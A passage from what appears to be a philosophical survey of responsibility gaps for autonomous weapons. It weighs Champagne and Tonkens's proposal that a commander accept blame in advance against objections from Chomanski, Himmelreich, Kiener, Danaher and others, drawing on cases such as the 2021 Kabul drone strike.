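The objections so far have been that the wrong person will suffer. In *A Moral Bind*, Chomanski (2023) doubts that anyone in the armed forces would. Chomanski imagines Jay, a senior official who takes Taddeo and Blanchard's gambit on a non-lethal weapon that then causes serious damage. Chomanski argues that if Jay is morally responsible for the damage, he should face some adverse legal, professional or reputational consequence unless there is an excellent reason to spare him. Jay may feel remorse, and outsiders may condemn him, but Chomanski thinks the gambit is seriously incomplete unless the institution also holds him to account.

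Chomanski's main example is a US drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021, which killed ten civilians. The Center for Civilians in Conflict identifies them as the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi, three of his children, a cousin, and five other children, three of them aged three or younger. The Pentagon first said the strike had prevented an attack on US troops, and later admitted it was a tragic mistake. The Air Force inspector general found confirmation bias, communication breakdowns and errors in execution, but no wrongdoing or negligence. *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (Baldor 2021) reported that two senior generals had recommended improvements to strike operations but no discipline. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved their recommendations, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

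Chomanski argues that such outcomes have structural causes and cites a 2014 Amnesty International report on Afghanistan. Investigators rely heavily on soldiers' accounts, and a commander can block the prosecution of a subordinate even when the case might expose the commander's mistakes. Outsiders exert little pressure, because voters and politicians know little about foreign policy and, as of 2010, only ten reporters covered the Pentagon full-time. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) challenges the Pentagon's statement to Congress that it has a strong record of obeying the law of war.

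Chomanski criticizes the gambit and extends the doubt to the blank check only in a single, undeveloped remark in parentheses. The Kabul case is also an imperfect test of either proposal, since people chose the target and nobody had agreed to take the blame. If someone had signed a blank check, she could still have been blamed after the finding of no negligence, because she would have accepted blame regardless of fault. But the same generals and defense secretary would have decided whether to punish her, and they would probably have been reluctant to ruin a colleague whom investigators had just cleared.

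Champagne and Tonkens do not cite Chomanski's article, published the same year as their defense, but they anticipate the point. They reply that lenient treatment of the powerful would be a problem for all five responses, and that the blank check at least identifies the right person to blame, "whether or not that target is actually reached". The comparison is fair, but it is in tension with their case against pretense. If a general signs in public and then keeps her post after a massacre, the victims' families have also been offered a pretense of accountability. She also has little reason to fear a punishment that never comes, so the deterrent disappears.

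Even if a commander were punished, little might change. Champagne and Tonkens imagine a cynic who says that, after each conviction, a new volunteer will sign and the carnage will resume. They answer that people learn from disasters, so volunteers should become scarcer, and that the alternative is to let armies use the robots with nobody responsible. But armies have a steady supply of ambitious officers. An institution that gives up one of them after each atrocity and carries on as before is using them as scapegoats, even if they all signed freely.

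### Too frightened to switch it on

Chomanski also raises the opposite worry, that the threat of blame might work too well. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration have long argued that it approves drugs too slowly because the public blames it for deaths caused by a bad drug but not for those a delayed drug would have prevented. In the early 1980s, Henry Miller's team at the agency was ready to approve genetically engineered human insulin after four months, at a time when reviews averaged more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because the quick approval would look bad if something went wrong. Miller got the approval from the supervisor's boss while the supervisor was on vacation.

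A military decision-maker could reason the same way. Chomanski's example is Kay, who can deploy a weapon that a risk-benefit analysis clearly favors, but only by acting before an ethics audit is complete. She will face harsh blame if she deploys the weapon and it fails, but none if she waits and people die, so she waits.

The armed forces can be overcautious too, though Chomanski acknowledges that soldiers are presumably more willing to take risks than drug regulators. United Nations peacekeepers near Srebrenica did not intervene when Bosnian Serb forces killed around 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. The UN later allowed most missions to use force to protect civilians, but the lawyers Cedric Ryngaert and Nico Schrijver say peacekeepers rarely do, partly because they "fear penalties for action rather than for inaction". Chomanski does not claim that fear of blame was the main cause of the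 inaction at Srebrenica, and only speculates about why armies would be so lenient in Kabul and so cautious on peacekeeping missions, suggesting among other things that peacekeepers receive conflicting orders from the UN and their own governments.

Champagne and Tonkens reply that an army can give up autonomous robots and still use simpler ones, which may offer most or all of the same benefits while leaving a human clearly responsible. This reply defends the blank check well, since the blank check does not cover the simpler robots. It helps Taddeo and Blanchard less, because their gambit extends to many of them.

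The worry about caution also depends on the weapons saving lives. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to help identify targets, had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Maven assists human decision-makers, so this is only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons. Still, anyone who says that a commander's caution leads to more deaths should have to show that the weapon is safer than the alternative. Filler argues that if a more precise and tightly constrained system really is available, a commander who refuses it to keep her conscience clear is accepting harm she could have avoided.

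One remedy would be to blame commanders for wrongly refusing as well. But the blank check depends on the commander being free to refuse, and the more she stands to lose by refusing, the less her signature justifies blaming her.

### Who arranges the blame

Filler, who is not responding to Champagne and Tonkens, argues that any accountability gap around military AI comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and not from the technology itself. Human decisions in battle have always been hard to reconstruct, and a machine's records may make this easier. The danger is that senior leaders will plead ignorance of how the system works and let their subordinates take the blame.

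Filler would prevent this by requiring commanders to understand when a system is reliable before they use it. Developers would answer for foreseeable design flaws, operators for their judgment on the spot, commanders for authorizing the weapon, and states for the rules. Like Champagne and Tonkens, Filler uses the example of a ship's captain. If the ship collides with another while she is asleep, the navy removes her from command, and Filler explains that leaders lose their posts when they fail to build crews that can act responsibly without them. Her removal is then based on how she ran the ship, so she is much less like a scapegoat. The example does not fit Ortiz, who did her job well. Filler would instead have forbidden her to use a weapon that nobody could reliably understand.

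Institutions can also change the risks after someone has agreed to bear them. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a program to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping civilians' locations in real time and studying the risks more closely before an attack. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reported that the Trump administration ended the program in 2025, and that current and former officials believed it would almost certainly have reduced the number of noncombatants harmed over the following year. A commander who had accepted blame in advance in 2024, counting on those precautions, would still have been liable to blame after other people removed them.

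## Is there a gap, and is it the one the proposal fills?

The blank check is useful only if nobody would otherwise be responsible for a robot's atrocity. Some philosophers argue that the commander would already be responsible, or that many people would be. Others agree that something is missing when a machine kills, but a commander who volunteers to take the blame may not be able to supply it. Most of these philosophers never discuss Champagne and Tonkens, so their arguments bear on the proposal only indirectly.

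### Control over a risk

Sparrow thought it unfair to blame a commander because she does not control which targets the weapon picks. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, replies that she does control the *risk* that it will pick the wrong ones. Himmelreich does not mention Champagne and Tonkens's blank check, but if this control is enough to make the commander responsible, she does not need to accept blame in advance.

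On Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order that makes the difference. The outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if she gave the order, and in none of them if she did not. Suppose General Ortiz sends a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a particular convoy. Himmelreich would distinguish two outcomes:

- **The weapon flies and bombs this convoy.** Ortiz does not control this, because in similar situations the weapon would have bombed something else or nothing.
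- **The weapon flies and bombs some target or none.** Ortiz does control this, because it happens whenever she gives the order and never happens otherwise.

To show that the second kind of control matters, Himmelreich imagines a killer whose machine kills one of two victims at random. Nobody would excuse the killer because he could not control which one died. But the killer, unlike Ortiz, has evil intentions, so Himmelreich adds a mountain rescue. A commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, everyone knows the attempt is risky, and the climber and a ranger die. The commander wanted the opposite and may not be to blame, but people can still ask her to justify sending the rangers.

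Responsibility also seems to require foresight. Himmelreich thinks commanders will usually have it, because all soldiers and weapons sometimes hit the wrong target, and armies test new weapons and tell commanders how often they fail. The same reasoning applies whether the weapon mistakes surrendering soldiers for fighters or, as in Sparrow's story, bombs them knowingly.

The second outcome is so broad that controlling it amounts to little more than deciding whether to deploy the weapon. So Himmelreich has shown that Ortiz must answer for taking a risk, which is much less than being to blame for a massacre. Himmelreich accepts this. He says that negligence or recklessness would be enough to make a commander blameworthy, but otherwise leaves the conditions for blame open. His argument also assumes that Ortiz could have chosen not to deploy the weapon. On his view, a signature would add nothing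 to Ortiz's duty to explain herself, so Champagne and Tonkens would have to show that it adds blame.

Champagne and Tonkens mention Himmelreich only in passing. They write that if someone can connect a specific person to a specific robotic act in the ways Himmelreich discusses, the robot was not truly autonomous and does not need their solution. But anyone who can leave a robot switched off controls the risk it poses, however independently it behaves afterward. If that counts as a connection, no robot that a person has to activate is truly autonomous, and the blank check never applies. If it does not count, they cannot use the signer's decision to activate the robot to explain why it is fair to blame her.

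### Harm that nobody could foresee

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, argues that people can be responsible for what they have set in motion even if they cannot control it. According to the chapter, they are responsible if they helped to cause the outcome, were able to weigh their options and decide, and knew what they needed to know. A driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist cannot control the car at that moment, but she is still responsible because she knew this could happen and chose to drive.

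The chapter treats a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon in the same way, on the principle that "those who take risks accept responsibility for that risk". The chapter does not mention the blank check, but its principle would make a signature redundant, because Ortiz would already have accepted responsibility by deploying the weapon.

A driver who knows she may have a seizure at any time is arguably reckless. The comparison with her suits General Hale, who ignored warnings about her weapon, better than it suits Ortiz. Ortiz is more like a driver whose doctors have cleared her after years without a seizure, and few people would want to punish that driver. This matters because the chapter defines a morally responsible person as someone it would be right to punish or reward, even if nobody does.

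The chapter allows that a gap may remain where the consequences are unforeseeable. The legal scholar Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, finds a similar limit in the law. He reviews doctrines that Neha Jain, also a legal scholar, had applied to autonomous weapons. One is command responsibility, which applies to a superior who had effective control over subordinates, knew or should have known about their crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine might cover a robot that acts for its own reasons, if its behavior is rational enough for a commander to anticipate.

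The doctrine is harder to apply to a robot that adapts to its surroundings in ways that even its developers may not understand. A court would have to decide whether the commander was reckless or negligent, and lawyers disagree about what recklessness requires. Some think she must have foreseen the specific harm that occurred, and others think she need only have foreseen that general kind of harm. Danaher notes that a standard that makes commanders easy to convict could discourage armies from using or developing these weapons.

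Champagne and Tonkens want the commander who signs to answer even for unprecedented harms, though signing cannot make such harms foreseeable. Their proposal has the most to add in these cases, where the commander also knows least about what she is agreeing to.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller doubts that such cases are a special problem. When a human soldier kills the wrong people by mistake, the law treats it as an accident of war and nobody is guilty of a crime. Heller argues that autonomous weapons raise a concern only if they create larger gaps than human soldiers already do. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) disputes this. If Heller is right, nobody needs to volunteer to take the blame in Ortiz's case, because armies already accept accidents like it. But Sparrow objected to weapons that would *typically* cause deaths with nobody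 to blame, so the disagreement depends partly on how often such deaths would occur.

### Too many people to question

In the 2024 article on strict answerability, Kiener argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, because many people are strictly answerable when a complex machine fails.

In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tires that grip less well in the wet. Neither choice would have caused a crash alone, but together they do, and both Carol and Dan must answer for it. Kiener denies that the responsibility is split between them, with half going to each. A small contribution may weaken a person's duty to answer, but it does not remove it. A person is not answerable if their faulty backup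 system *would* have caused the crash but something else caused it first.

The engineers, testers and officers behind Ortiz's weapon could therefore all owe the families an answer. Kiener thinks this creates a dilemma, since it is impractical to question everyone and unjust to single out a few people arbitrarily. The Cambridge chapter describes a similar difficulty with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Several people were responsible, but it was very hard to work out what each was responsible for.

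Accepting responsibility in advance would be useful here, because the families would know whom to approach first. Kiener gives volunteers this kind of role, though the article does not mention the blank check. A person who comes forward permits others to hold her answerable, so singling her out is no longer arbitrary. Kiener adds that this makes it easier to see how people can take responsibility at will, because they do not have to create it from nothing.

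Kiener would still disagree with Champagne and Tonkens about people who haven't volunteered. Champagne and Tonkens hold that only people who vouched for an autonomous robot can rightly be made to answer for it, which would excuse an engineer who never did. On Kiener's view, the engineer remains answerable even if Ortiz volunteers.

Davidovic (2025), in *Bridging Responsibility Gaps for Warfighting AI*, also looks beyond a single commander. Werner (2025), in *BABL AI Chief Ethics Officer Publishes Groundbreaking Research on Responsibility*, an announcement from the AI auditing company where Davidovic works, reports that Davidovic identifies several gaps, with sources ranging from opaque algorithms to decisions spread across many people. Davidovic's remedies include better organizational design, human oversight and technical transparency, with a clear allocation of responsibility from development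 through post-operation review. A commander's signature could record part of that allocation, but it would not make an opaque algorithm easier to understand, and a commander who cannot find out why her weapon fired can explain little to the families.

### The wish to see someone punished

The families may want someone punished as well as answers. In 2016 Danaher introduced the term "retribution gap" for the mismatch between people's desire to punish someone for harm caused by a robot and the lack of anyone who deserves punishment. Paying compensation does not close this gap. The gap is also dangerous, because people who badly want a culprit may settle for someone who is not to blame.

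The public wants *deserved* punishment. Although the blank check seems well suited to this problem because it provides a willing person who can suffer, Ortiz would not deserve punishment if Kiener is right that consent cannot make a faultless person blameworthy. Punishing her might then calm only people who did not know, or did not care, that she had done nothing wrong.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, call the proposal "basically a form of scapegoating" that blames whoever holds the highest office. They report that critics have faulted such arrangements for leaving the retribution gap open, and add that the proposal cannot cover self-driving cars, whose users hold no high office. This last objection does not apply to the 2023 version, which lets anyone who activates a robot vouch for it. Like Taddeo and Blanchard, they give too little weight to the signer's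 consent.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would instead hold the user responsible. They argue that a machine has no right to act freely, because it cannot recognize the same right in others. A user who deploys the machine lends it her own right, which depends on her duty to respect other people's. Like the blank check, this assigns responsibility before the machine acts, but it does not require a signature. But their argument draws on the theory that wrongdoers forfeit some of their rights, and a careful user does not seem to be a wrongdoer.

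Champagne and Tonkens say they may not need to take a side on whether wrongdoers deserve punishment apart from its good effects. They find it hard to see why anyone who thinks so would object if punishment also deterred. But such a person would accept deterrence and object instead that Ortiz is not the wrongdoer.

Champagne and Tonkens's best attempt at an answer is the case of a parent who trusts a neighbor to babysit. The neighbor promises to be good, then kills the child. Nobody tries the parent for murder. Champagne and Tonkens say this is because the neighbor is there to be punished, whereas a robot would not care about being punished. But if the neighbor died before the trial, nobody would be left to punish and we still would not try the parent for murder, so the lack of a culprit does not make someone else guilty.

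One could also ask whether the gap needs filling. Kiener challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to explain what blame would add once people reliably answer for the harm they cause. The Cambridge chapter considers two purposes of holding people responsible: preventing further harm, which an engineer may be able to do by repairing the system, and affirming the victim's worth, which a funeral also does. Many bereaved parents would find a funeral a poor substitute for a trial, however, and the chapter does not claim that a gap would never matter.

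Champagne and Tonkens consider replacing punishment with payments to victims, but reject the idea because it would "bypass consciousness but also justice". They want someone to be punished justly, so they cannot easily do without a signer who deserves punishment.

### Four gaps and a disputed endorsement

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that there are several gaps. The blank check does better with some than with others:

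- **Culpability.** AI can behave in ways that upset the usual assumptions about what a defendant intended, knew or could foresee, so it may be impossible to show that anyone was at fault. Champagne and Tonkens aim mainly at this gap. Their proposal names a person to punish, but this closes the gap only if consent can replace fault.
- **Moral accountability.** People should be able to explain their conduct to those it affects. The blank check identifies someone who owes an explanation but does not ensure that she has one.
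- **Public accountability.** Officials owe explanations to citizens as well as to victims. A public signature helps here because a president could not later deny having approved the robots. Citizens would still need access to records and someone with the power to question her.
- **Active responsibility.** People should work to prevent harm before it happens. Champagne and Tonkens expect the signer to insist on longer training and to keep the robot switched off until she trusts it. But the engineers might become less careful once somebody else has agreed to take the blame.

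Champagne and Tonkens claim that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci "end up endorsing a blank check approach". As evidence they quote a passage about a commander with enough knowledge and training whose weapon unlawfully kills civilians. It describes the commander as "accountable and culpable for his conscious decision to deploy an unpredictable technical system". The passage treats managers of car companies and heads of road safety agencies similarly if they knowingly allow insufficiently predictable vehicles onto the road.

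The passage doesn't endorse the proposal, because it bases blame on the commander's decision, made with knowledge of the danger, and doesn't mention agreeing to take the blame. Its reasoning would apply to Hale whether or not she had signed, and perhaps to Ortiz too, if deploying any unpredictable weapon is wrong. Champagne and Tonkens partly concede this when they add that responsibility must also be voluntary and accepted beforehand, since that requirement distinguishes their proposal. The passage is closer to Himmelreich's view that a commander is responsible for the risks she chooses to take.

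### Blaming the machine

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's summary of *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Tigard thinks our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology. He divides the debate into techno-optimists, who think we can bridge the gap and want to keep using the technology, and techno-pessimists, who want to cut back or stop. Champagne and Tonkens, whom another group of philosophers has classed as optimists, prefer to call themselves "techno-pragmatists" because they do not assume that anyone should deploy these robots and want to attach consequences to the hope that all will go well.

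Tigard also thinks we can direct some of our responses at the machines. They cannot suffer as we do, but Tigard argues that they "can and often should be targeted with reparative measures". In a companion article, *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), Tigard suggests that a machine might learn from the consequences of its mistakes, much as engineers already train AI systems by rewarding some behavior and penalizing the rest. Champagne and Tonkens list this article among the works that have given their proposal attention, but the passages they quote from it are about how people treat machines, not about the blank check.

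They reply that this is pretense, like the hanging of the pig at Falaise, because robots neither care nor feel. They think it odd to claim the same uncertainty about machines we built ourselves that we may have about other people's minds. Fining a company is different, in their view, because real people eventually feel the loss.

The reply is convincing if the aim is to punish the robot, but less so if the aim is to correct it, because retraining can change how a robot behaves even if the robot feels nothing. Retraining would not satisfy people who want retribution, but punishing a volunteer who was not at fault should not satisfy them either. An army could also retrain the robot and still require Ortiz to answer for having sent it.
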